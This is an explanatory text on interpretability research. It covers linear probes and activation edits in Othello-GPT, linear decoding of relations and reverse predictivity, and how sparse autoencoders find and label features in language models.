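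By the same algebra, if a network had directions for s and t, a linear probe would find "black" and fail to find "mine". Neither word is simpler in itself, but "mine" is more useful for predicting legal moves because the rules are the same for both players once the colours are swapped.

So whether a linear translation exists depends partly on which human concepts the researcher chooses. This is a small problem in Othello, because a person can count the moves, work out t and multiply the linear map's output by it to translate the whole board into black and white. Choosing the right concepts was harder. The researchers knew the rules and had only a few alternatives to consider, but the conclusion they first published was still wrong. With a language model, an inaccurate probe may mean that the model lacks the concept, that it represents the concept nonlinearly, or that it linearly represents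 a closely related concept that nobody has tried.

Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. For example, if a neuron in a model of gravity held the squared distance between two objects, it would represent distance nonlinearly but squared distance, the quantity Newton's law uses, linearly.

The Othello case is less open than most to Lee and colleagues' complaint about the weak hypothesis, which is that new labels are too convenient an answer to a failed probe. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted that Li's probes were computing the board from an underlying linear representation, while Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a truly nonlinear one. The new labels also passed a test independent of probe accuracy.

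### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a linear representation and using it. For a given layer with activations h, set of inputs, feature y, error measure ℓ and tolerance ε, a model has *formed* a linear representation of the feature if some W and b keep the average of ℓ(Wh + b, y) over those inputs at or below ε. The model *uses* that representation if a specified edit to h changes the output in the way that a different value of the feature would. An accurate probe establishes only that the model has formed the representation.

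Othello-GPT is a good subject for the second test, because the rules determine exactly which moves should become legal if a disc changes colour. Li and colleagues adjusted the activation by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe classified the disc as its new colour. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely moves and counted as mistakes both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edits reduced the average number of mistakes per board from 2.68 to 0.12. They worked just as well for boards that no legal game could reach.

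Nanda and colleagues did the same with plain addition. To turn one of "your" discs into one of "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. This cut the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly better than gradient descent on the nonlinear probe. They removed discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 mistakes. These results are much stronger evidence than the 99% accuracy because they show that the later layers respond to the direction as if it stood for the disc.

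A probe can also read information that the model does not use. Hazineh and colleagues edited the board represented in one layer at a time and compared the model's predictions with those for a game that really had the edited board. The edits worked best in the middle layers. In the last two layers they had no effect on the next move, even though the probes there were about 99.5% accurate. Similarly, a one-layer network played legal moves about 95% of the time and a linear probe could recover its board, but editing the board did not change its moves. A network with four layers and one attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) was enough for the edits to work.

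Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board in its middle layers and has largely chosen its moves by the end. If so, the board is still represented in the last layers but little used there. Someone who picked a layer by probe accuracy alone would pick one of the worst for changing the network's behaviour.

However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one. Nanda and colleagues found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough layers. They suggest that information from earlier layers may survive in the residual stream, or that later layers may undo the edit. Hazineh and colleagues found that single-layer edits lost much of their effect towards the end of a game, and wondered whether the network was relying on superficial patterns by then. Consistent with this idea, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the network often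 computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Yet their edits still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 mistakes compared with 1.99 without an edit. They think the network may have several mechanisms for choosing moves, only some of which depend on the board.

### Linear maps between facts

Much of what a language model stores consists of relations, such as the one between France and Paris, rather than a list of properties like those that describe a board. The word analogies in the previous section treated a relation as a fixed displacement. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, modeled it as multiplying by a matrix and then adding a displacement.

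Take the text "Miles Davis plays the", which a good model continues with "trumpet". Let s be the activation at the end of the name "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two. Hernandez and colleagues asked whether a single formula,

o ≈ βWs + b,

could replace all of them for every musician. They did not find W by regression on the answers. They computed how each coordinate of o responds to a tiny change in each coordinate of s, which gives a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian*, and averaged this matrix over eight examples. The number β, which is greater than 1, corrects for the fact that this procedure underestimates the slope.

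They scored the formula in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same first token. *Causality* tests an edit. Cat Stevens played the guitar, so if o′ is the last-layer activation for him, adding W⁻¹(o′ − o) to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model say that Davis played the guitar. (In practice they used an approximate inverse, since inverting W exactly is unreliable.)

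Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the formula recovered the model's answers for most subjects. A displacement without a matrix and a regression on the same eight examples both did worse. The formula works well for getting from a country to its capital, but not from a company to its chief executive. The test counted only subjects for which GPT-J gave the right answer, so the model can name these executives, but it seems to find the names by a computation that one linear map doesn't capture.

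Both relations pair one proper name with another, so their form doesn't explain the difference. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the training data. For 25 factual relations, they counted how often each subject occurred near its object in the public training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models. They repeated this at eight stages of training for the OLMo models.

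The causality score correlated more strongly with the average number of joint occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The score was nearly always over 0.9 when the average count was above about 1,000 joint occurrences for the larger OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo model. It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Some relations had good linear maps even below the threshold.

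Merullo and colleagues preferred causality to faithfulness because a formula that always returns the same answer looks faithful if the model gives that answer to nearly every question. They also left out the relation between landmarks and continents, because 74% of the answers were "Antarctica". Probes in general can look faithful in the same way when a model's answers rarely vary.

The finding is a correlation. Models also recall frequent facts more accurately, and Merullo and colleagues did not test whether changing the training data would make a linear map appear or disappear. Lee and colleagues regard it as an open question whether frequency is the cause. If it is, that would limit the usefulness of translation, because linear maps would be most reliable for facts that the training text repeats thousands of times, which people can usually check without looking inside the model, and least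 reliable for rare facts.

Some of the failures may also come from the method. Hernandez and colleagues had reported that the answer's output vector (u_y in the previous section) was not linearly encoded. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) uses far more examples per relation and a training objective based on cosine similarity, and finds that a linear map can recover these vectors. It measures recovery by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right answer comes first in the list of candidates, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, this averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. Some relations may still have no good linear map, but the earlier work may sometimes have missed one because eight examples were too few to find it.

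### What a random network can do

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that an accurate linear probe doesn't show that training built anything. Suppose a few hidden quantities z, such as the positions of objects, determine a picture, and a network with random weights processes the picture. Each coordinate of the activation is then some arbitrary nonlinear function of z. With enough such functions, a weighted sum of them can approximate almost any smooth function of z, including z itself, as closely as one likes. A linear probe can therefore accurately read z from a sufficiently wide network that has learned nothing.

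Their remedy is to run the regression backwards. An ordinary probe predicts z from the activation h. *Reverse predictivity* measures how well the best linear map predicts h from z:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖h − (Vz + μ)‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where E is the average over inputs, V is the best-fitting matrix and μ is a constant vector. This is the share of the activation's total variance that the chosen quantities explain linearly.

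The book reviews from the first section, with h = (c, c²), show the difference. A linear probe recovers c perfectly from h, so the ordinary R² is 1. In the reverse direction, a linear map from c predicts the first coordinate perfectly. If the three values of c (−1, 0 and 1) are equally common, c and c² are uncorrelated, so the map explains none of the variance in the second coordinate. The two coordinates have variances of 2/3 and 2/9, so R²_rev = (2/3)/(2/3 + 2/9) = 0.75. If the activation were (c, 10c²), the probe would be just as accurate, but R²_rev would fall to 0.03. Reverse predictivity therefore tests what the first section called composition.

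Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two hidden quantities. They computed 256 fixed random waves from these quantities and fed them into small networks. Some networks kept their random weights, and others were trained to output the two quantities through a linear readout. At a width of about 100, the ordinary R² was already close to 1 for both the random and the trained networks. The reverse R² of the random networks levelled off at about 0.2.

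Training without *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, did not produce a simple linear representation. At a width of 1,024, networks trained without it had a reverse R² of 0.78, compared with 0.99 for networks trained with it. The ordinary R² was 1.000 in both cases, so a probe could not have distinguished them. Kutluozen and colleagues propose that weight decay discourages the large weights a readout needs to recover a quantity from a direction in which the activations vary little, and that training therefore gives the quantity a larger share of the variance.

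A test on real models used 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with the positions of four people and two animals as the hidden quantities. DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, had an ordinary R² of 0.88 and a reverse R² of 0.18. The same design with random weights had 0.33 and 0.02. The 0.33 is sensitive to how the probe is fitted, and a better-tuned fit raised it to 0.66, leaving a much smaller gap. The roughly tenfold gap in reverse R² is clearer evidence that training organised the activations around position.

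A reverse R² of 0.18 is better than it sounds because the maximum possible value is below 1. Twelve coordinates can explain at most the variance along the twelve directions in which the activations vary most. In one of the styles, this ceiling was 0.61, and DINOv3 reached about 35% of it, compared with 5% with random weights. On photographs of faces, DINOv3 and a second model, CLIP, reached 28–36% of their ceilings, compared with 7–11% with random weights.

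Reverse R² has problems too. On two standard sets of artificial images, the random model had a higher reverse R² than the trained model, despite a lower ordinary R², because nearly all the variation in its activations was in a few directions. Some comparisons changed sign when Kutluozen and colleagues encoded the hidden quantities differently. Reverse R² also gives little weight to sparse features in superposition, which account for little variance however important they are, and it gives a low score to a concept that lies along a curve.

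We shouldn't want every model to have a high reverse R². If a model represents thousands of things, most of its variance can't come from the positions of six figures. Within the DINOv3 family, larger models had a higher ordinary R² than smaller ones (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26), presumably because they represent more other things. Kutluozen and colleagues don't expect the reverse R² of general-purpose models to approach 1. A low reverse R² isn't a problem for someone who wants to monitor a single concept, provided the probe keeps working on new kinds of input.

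That condition is harder to meet. When Kutluozen and colleagues trained probes on one drawing style and tested them on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. In a model with random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23, so the trained model's directions did carry over to some extent. But the predicted values did not carry over, and without recalibration their R² was as low as −58.8, far worse than guessing the average. After rescaling on examples from the new style, R² was still only 0.16 in one direction of transfer and 0.31 in the other. The researchers expect that steering a model along a direction with low reverse predictivity will fail in a similar way on unfamiliar inputs. They have not tested this, and their experiments do not include language models.

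## How does a sparse autoencoder look for features without labels?

A linear probe can find only concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled, as the dispute over Othello showed. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) first finds directions that account for a model's activations, and people then try to name those directions.

An SAE is a small neural network, separate from the language model under study. The method comes from sparse dictionary learning, a technique from the 1990s. It assumes composition, h = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …, as described in the first section, but the directions gⱼ and strengths fⱼ are unknown. The main clue to finding them is sparsity, which means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any one input.

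### The algorithm

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a simple version in four steps:

1. *Collect activations.* Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation h at one layer for every token.
2. *Encode.* Compute a = ReLU(Mh + b), where M is a matrix and b is a vector of constants. Each entry of a is the strength of one *latent*, a hidden unit of the SAE and a candidate for a feature.
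3. *Rebuild.* Compute ĥ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where vᵢ is the i-th row of M. These rows are the *dictionary*.
4. *Adjust.* Change M and b by gradient descent to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖² + α(a₁ + a₂ + …), averaged over the activations.

The first term in step 4 is the rebuilding error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by α. Pythia-70M, one of the small open models in the study, has a residual stream of 512 dimensions, so a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions contains 1,024 directions.

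### What each part is for

Most autoencoders compress their input, but an SAE usually has more latents than the activation has dimensions, to allow for superposition. With twice as many latents as dimensions, an SAE can rebuild every activation perfectly with a dictionary that just lists the neurons again. It needs only one latent for the positive part of each neuron and one for the negative part, so that a neuron at −3 becomes a latent at 3 whose direction points backwards along that neuron's axis.

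The penalty favors latents whose directions match common activations. Suppose (1, 1) is a common activation. Rebuilding it from the two axes takes two latents at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) rebuilds it at strength √2 ≈ 1.41, so the penalty is lower. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

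The penalty works only if the dictionary directions have a fixed length. Otherwise training could double the length of every vᵢ and halve every aᵢ, which would halve the penalty and leave the rebuilt activation unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rescale each row of M to length 1.

The ReLU makes the strength of an absent feature exactly zero and stops any strength from being negative. Without a nonlinear step, the method would reduce to principal component analysis, a much older technique. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that this technique gives the smallest rebuilding error when the encoder and decoder are both linear. It finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, and there can't be more of these than the data have dimensions.

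An SAE doesn't have to use the same matrix M to encode and to rebuild. Cunningham and colleagues shared the matrix because they expected the direction that detects a feature to be nearly the same as the direction that represents it, and because sharing halves the memory required. Many other SAEs learn two separate matrices, and this has caused some confusion about which one holds a feature's "true" direction. Garg and colleagues argue that both can be right, one for reading the feature and one for writing it. They prove that a feature's two directions can be almost perpendicular, but must nearly coincide if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the readings are accurate.

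### A linear decoder and a nonlinear encoder

An SAE models activations as weighted sums of feature directions, so step 3 is linear. Step 2 is nonlinear because a matrix alone can't recover all the features if there are more of them than the activation has dimensions. A matrix applied to d numbers gives outputs that span at most d dimensions.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with unit vectors at 120° to each other:

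v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The inner product of any two of the vectors v₁, v₂ and v₃ is −1/2, and the three add up to zero. A linear readout for the second feature should give 0, 1 and 0 on these vectors, which add up to 1. But because the vectors add up to zero, the outputs of any linear function on them must also add up to zero, so no such readout exists. Adding a constant of 1/3 can correct these three outputs, but the readout then gives 1/3 instead of 0 when no feature is active.

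Now let the second feature have strength 2, so that h = 2v₂. The inner products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU returns 0, 2 and 0, which are exactly the strengths of the three features. The same holds for any other strength of the second feature.

With two active features, the result is worse. If the first two have strength 1, h = v₁ + v₂ and the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder picks the correct features but returns both at half strength, because each partly cancels the other. If all three are equally active, h is zero. As Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder of any kind can distinguish this from an input with no active features.

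The half-strength error is different because the correct strengths can still be recovered from the activation h. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number t to all three strengths leaves h unchanged, and the possible answers are (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If no strength can be negative, t is at least 0, and the answer with the smallest total is (1, 1, 0). A simple procedure finds this answer by encoding h, subtracting the rebuilt activation, encoding what is left, adding the result to the first strengths, and repeating. The two strengths go from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approach 1.

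Sparse coding searches afresh for the active features in each input. An SAE instead runs its encoder once per input, which is fast enough for millions of activations. Replacing a fresh search on every input with one learned function is called *amortised inference*, and the accuracy lost by doing so is the *amortisation gap*. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and one simple nonlinearity must have this gap when two or more features can be active at once, even in cases where a full search would succeed. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised approximation to sparse coding.

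### TopK and JumpReLU

The sparsity penalty is there to turn off unnecessary latents, but it also makes the necessary ones too weak. Suppose a single feature of true strength s is active and its direction is already in the dictionary. Step 4 then minimises (s − a)² + αa, and the minimum is at a = s − α/2. With α = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 is estimated as 1.8.

The constants in b can remove false readings, but they also weaken true ones. In the pentagon from the first section, five unit vectors lie 72° apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 2, the input's inner products with the five vectors are 2, 0.62, 0.62, −1.62 and −1.62. ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero but leaves two false readings of 0.62. Setting each constant to −0.62 removes them but cuts the true reading from 2 to 1.38.

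*TopK* SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the K largest latents for each token, setting the rest to zero. With K = 1, the SAE recovers exactly 2 in the pentagon example. Researchers can choose the number of active latents directly, whereas with a penalty they have to adjust α and see how many remain. O'Neill and colleagues credit a 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues with showing that TopK simplifies tuning and improves the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. However, K is the same for every token, so an SAE with K = 1 misses the second of two active features, while one with K = 2 keeps one of the false readings of 0.62 in the pentagon example.

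*JumpReLU*, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied to SAEs in 2024, gives each latent its own threshold. A value above the threshold passes through unchanged and a value below it becomes zero, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. With a threshold of 1, the feature of strength 2 again comes back as exactly 2. If two neighbouring features in the pentagon both have strength 1, their inner products are 1.31 and the other three are negative, so only those two pass. Their readings of 1.31 are still too high, because the threshold removes interference only from the latents it turns off. Because a latent's output jumps at its threshold, developers train the thresholds with an approximate gradient.

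### What compressed sensing promises

The theory of *compressed sensing* establishes when many sparse quantities can be recovered from few measurements, provided the dictionary is known. Let D be a matrix whose m columns are the feature directions in d dimensions, and let f be a list of m strengths, at most k of which are nonzero. In 2006, Candès, Tao, Donoho and others showed that some D with d = O(k log(m/k)) allows exact recovery of every such f from h = Df, where O means "at most a constant times". The recovery method, used above for the three vectors, is to choose the list with the smallest total of absolute values among all those that give the right h.

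Sparse recovery works only for some choices of D. A standard sufficient condition is the *restricted isometry property*, under which D roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. The limit is 2k because the difference between two lists with k nonzero entries can have up to 2k of them, and if D sent that difference to zero, both lists would produce the same activation. The three vectors at 120° fail this condition for k = 2, since (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both give h = v₁ + v₂. The second list was ruled out only because strengths could not be negative.

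Large random matrices have the property with high probability. The directions in a trained language model may not, and Shi and colleagues say one would have to check before relying on these guarantees.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows D for a language model. An SAE has to learn the directions and the strengths together, and the guarantees of compressed sensing don't cover learning the directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated the two problems with simulated data whose true directions they knew. They trained SAEs on some combinations of features and tested them on others, for example training on features 1 and 2 together and on 2 and 3, then testing on 1 and 3. The SAEs failed on the new combinations. A separate search for each input recovered the features almost perfectly when it used the true dictionary. The same search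 still fell short when it used the SAE's learned dictionary, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong. In these simulations, the errors in the dictionary were therefore a bigger problem than the one-pass encoder.

Results on real models are also mixed. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) replaced one layer's activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions. Cross-entropy rose by 0.10 with a TopK SAE, by 0.13 with an SAE that refined its answer sixteen times, and by only 0.04 with matching pursuit, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. So extra computation in the encoder can help, depending on the kind of computation.

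### How many features can a linear map read?

Garg and colleagues studied how many features can be recovered with a matrix instead of a search. Let f be a list of m feature strengths between −1 and 1, at most k of them nonzero. They asked for two matrices, A for writing the features and B for reading them, such that every entry of BᵀAf is within ε of the matching entry of f, for every such list. They prove that d = O(k² log m) dimensions are enough, and that at least a constant times (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

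The first proof uses random directions. With d of order k² log m, the inner products between random unit vectors are probably all below ε/k. At most k features are active, so their combined interference with any reading is below k·ε/k = ε.

The second proof has to cover every possible choice of A and B. The matrix BᵀA has m rows and columns but a rank of at most d, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Such a low-rank matrix must also have fairly large off-diagonal entries. If d is too small, then for some feature, at least 2k other features each shift its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of these shift it in the same direction, and when those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

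For a fixed number of active features k, both linear readout and compressed sensing allow the total number of features m to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions d. But doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear readout, while it roughly doubles those needed for compressed sensing. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate this with a million features, of which 100 are active. The table extends their comparison, using natural logarithms and setting every unknown constant to 1.

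| Readout | Combinations covered | Dimensions | For m = 1,000,000 and k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest total | all | k log(m/k) are enough | 920 |
| One matrix | all | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary | 20,000 |
| One matrix | all | k² log m are enough | 138,000 |
| One matrix | any given one, with high probability | k log m are enough | 1,400 |

A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is more than 920 and far less than 20,000. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that a search could recover these features but a linear probe could not. The theorem does not establish this, because the constants are not really 1 and the lower bound assumes that ε is greater than √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is about 2.2 here, although no strength exceeds 1. Garg and colleagues have a version for features that are either present or absent, which requires only that k be less than √m, but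 it does not specify the constant either.

The last row of the table comes from Vompa, who dropped the demand that one matrix handle every combination. If the directions are random and someone fixes the set of active features without looking at them, interference mostly cancels out, and the necessary number of dimensions grows with k instead of k². His formula includes the constants. Without noise, it is approximately

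d ≥ (2k/ε²)·log(2m/δ),

where δ is the probability of failure. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the million features with 100 active need about 15,300 dimensions instead of 1,400. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula guarantees accurate readings for up to 26 active features. This is a cautious estimate, and random directions often do better, but a language model's directions aren't random, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Nobody knows the true m or k for a language model either. What the theorems do establish is that a linear readout may work well on ordinary combinations of features and fail on unusual ones, which is a concern for anyone who wants to catch rare behaviour.

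A result in Garg and colleagues also limits how much the nonlinear encoder can help an SAE. Suppose a feature is either present or absent, and ReLU(w·h + b) is positive exactly when it is present. Then w·h is greater than −b exactly when the feature is present, so a linear readout with a cut-off detects it just as well. In the three-vector example, the ReLU turned −1, 2, −1 into the correct strengths, but a cut-off at zero would have been enough to identify the active feature. For detecting features, the encoder in step 2 is therefore as limited as a set of linear probes and needs about as many dimensions. The same reasoning applies to JumpReLU, but not strictly to TopK, whose cut-off depends on all the latents.

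### From latents to words

Training produces a list of unnamed latents in arbitrary order. Latent 417 may be active on only some tokens, but nothing in the SAE connects it to a human concept. Ontology translation therefore needs a second step to describe each latent.

People can do this by reading the texts on which a latent is most active, but there are usually too many latents. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, present a map of one dictionary with 16,384 of them. Researchers therefore hand the job to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure that Bills and colleagues had introduced in 2023 for neurons:

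1. Collect passages in which the latent is active, and record its strength on each token.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a short description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give a language model the description and some new passages, and ask it to predict the latent's strength on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual strengths. This is the latent's interpretability score.

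A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the latent, and a score near 0 means the description doesn't help predict it. Suppose a latent has strengths 6, 0, 0 and 0 on the words "Paris", "London", "table" and "ran", and its description is "cities". The predictions might be 10, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.58. The description "French cities" would give predictions of 10, 0, 0 and 0 and a correlation of 1. The predicted strength for "Paris" is still too high, but this doesn't lower the score because correlation ignores scale.

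The score also depends on the choice of passages. If "green" replaced "London" in this test, "cities" would score 1 as well, and nobody would notice that the description was too broad. Cunningham and colleagues used both random passages and passages on which the latent was highly active.

Peng and colleagues describe a simpler variant. A language model compares texts on which the latent is strong with texts on which it is weak, and names the concept that the strong ones share. A model then marks whether other texts contain that concept, and the score measures how well these marks agree with the latent.

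In both versions, the describing model is given only the inputs that activate a latent, not how changing the latent affects the output. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this is especially limiting in later layers, where a latent is often best described by its effect on the next word. A high score is therefore evidence about what can be read from a latent, but not about whether the model being studied uses it.

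## What did the first sparse autoencoders trained on language models find?

Two studies in 2023 gave the first detailed answers. Both used models far smaller than any commercial one, so it was unclear whether the method would work on a large model until Anthropic and OpenAI tried it in 2024.

### Two small open models

Cunningham and colleagues applied the four steps from the previous section to Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. They compared the interpretability scores of 150 latents with those of 150 directions from each of four other sources: single coordinates of the activation (the nearest thing to neurons in the residual stream), random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the data differ most from a bell curve.

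In the early layers, the latents scored much higher than any of the alternatives. But by layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents were hardly better than the alternatives. This may be partly because the scores don't measure a latent's effect on the output. When Cunningham and colleagues scored the descriptions only on random passages, without adding ones that strongly activated the latent, all the scores fell, though the latents stayed ahead.

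The latents scored higher than the alternatives, but their scores weren't high. The first five in the layer 1 dictionary give an idea of a typical latent, since their order is arbitrary. GPT-4 described them as parts of personal names (score 0.33); actions performed by a subject or object (−0.11); the letter W and words that begin with it (0.55); the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns (0.57); and legal terms (0.19). Their average score is 0.31. The highest-scoring description lists several unrelated things, so a good score doesn't guarantee that a latent stands for one concept.

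Cunningham and colleagues examined a few latents more closely. One is active almost only on apostrophes, with weaker activity on other punctuation. Removing it from the activation mainly lowers the model's score for "s" as the next token, which makes sense because "s" follows the apostrophe in possessives and in "let's". But the latent isn't active on every apostrophe; other latents respond to those in "I'll" and "don't", and another to those in names such as O'Brien. "Apostrophe before an s" would therefore be a better translation than "apostrophe", and finding it required looking at both the input and the output.

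They also tested whether the dictionary isolates the parts of the activation that the model uses for a particular task. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They tried to make Pythia-410M continue as if the sentence had mentioned Vanessa instead of Bob. They ran the model on both sentences, recorded the strength of every latent, and replaced each activation h from the original sentence with

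h′ = h + Σ (aᵢ′ − aᵢ)vᵢ,

where aᵢ is a latent's strength in the original sentence, aᵢ′ is its strength in the Vanessa sentence, and the sum runs over the latents they had chosen to edit. A latent that drops from 3 to 0, for example, contributes −3vᵢ. A search procedure ranked the latents by how much editing each one helped, and the researchers worked down the list.

With sparse dictionaries, the edited model's predictions approached those for the Vanessa sentence after fewer and smaller edits than with principal components. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the sparser dictionaries could not ultimately bring the predictions as close, because they reconstructed the activations less accurately. The experiment shows that a sparse dictionary can separate useful parts of a computation. It did not test whether people have concepts for those parts, because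 nobody had to name a latent.

### A transformer with one layer

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied an even simpler model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations of these neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096. In a one-layer model, a latent has an almost linear effect on the scores of the next token, so it is possible to calculate directly which tokens it makes more likely. They acknowledge that this also makes linear features more likely in their model than in a deeper one.

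Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the paper, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. A neuron that responds to several things often seems to respond to only one if we look only at its strongest activations, so Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of strengths and rated each part of the range separately. He gave points for a confident and specific explanation that fitted both the texts and the tokens the latent promoted. He rated 412 of these parts, from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, while a score of 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't suggest what the neuron responded to.

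There was only one rater, so it is unknown how often a second person would have given the same explanations. Latents also scored higher than neurons on an automated test, though by a much smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each latent or neuron from its inputs, then used it to guess which tokens the latent or neuron would promote. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for random guessing.

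Four detailed case studies assessed each latent's *specificity* and *sensitivity*. Specificity is high if the concept is usually present when the latent is active, and sensitivity is high if the latent is usually active when the concept is present. A translator needs both, because if specificity is high but sensitivity is low, we can trust the latent when it is active but learn little when it is inactive.

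Measuring sensitivity requires a way to find the concept independently of the latent, so Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that they could define by their characters. They estimated

log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

for each piece of text s, which is positive if s is more likely in Arabic script than in the data as a whole. They did the same for Hebrew, for DNA sequences, which are long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and for base64, a code that represents computer files as strings of ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols.

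| Latent | Correlation with the character test | Correlation with the best match in a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

Arabic script made up only 0.13% of the tokens in the data, but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was strongly active. However, the latent also missed some Arabic script. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", all of which activated another latent. The dictionary therefore covers Arabic script fairly well, but detecting it would require combining several latents.

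Some correlations are low because the character test, which is the human definition of the concept, was worse than the latent, even for concepts as simple as these. For example, the DNA test missed a sequence with spaces in it that the latent detected. Bricken and colleagues sampled cases where the latent and the test disagreed, and judged that the latent did indicate DNA in all but two. The base64 test was too broad because it also accepted hexadecimal numbers, for which the dictionary has a separate latent.

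Bricken and colleagues then set the Arabic latent to zero on Arabic text, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held a latent at its highest observed strength, the model produced text that matched the latent's description. This is good evidence that the descriptions are right, because an SAE is trained only on activations, without information about how they affect the output.

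The researchers couldn't have found the Arabic latent by examining any single neuron. Its direction has sizeable components along 27 neurons. When they looked at the twenty examples that activated each neuron most strongly, only one neuron had any Arabic text among them, and only in a single example.

An SAE might find patterns in the text even if the model had learned nothing, since, as we saw, a linear probe can read a good deal from a random network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained a new SAE on it. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file". The researchers couldn't find sensible descriptions for the rest, which were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar kinds of text. They also trained a second model from a different random starting point. The typical latent had a correlation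 of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for neurons, so at least some of the dictionary isn't specific to one model.

In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with the paper, Nanda reported replicating the main results on another one-layer model. Many latents were interpretable, but more than half were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them were active together. He couldn't work out what the direction meant.

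The most interesting result for ontology translation may be a latent that marks base64 strings encoding ordinary text. The dictionary had three latents for base64. One responded more to letters and another to digits, but this one seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", the code for six spaces. No one would have thought to label examples of this concept for a linear probe. Recognising it also took people who knew how base64 works, so other latents may look meaningless only because nobody has put in the same effort.

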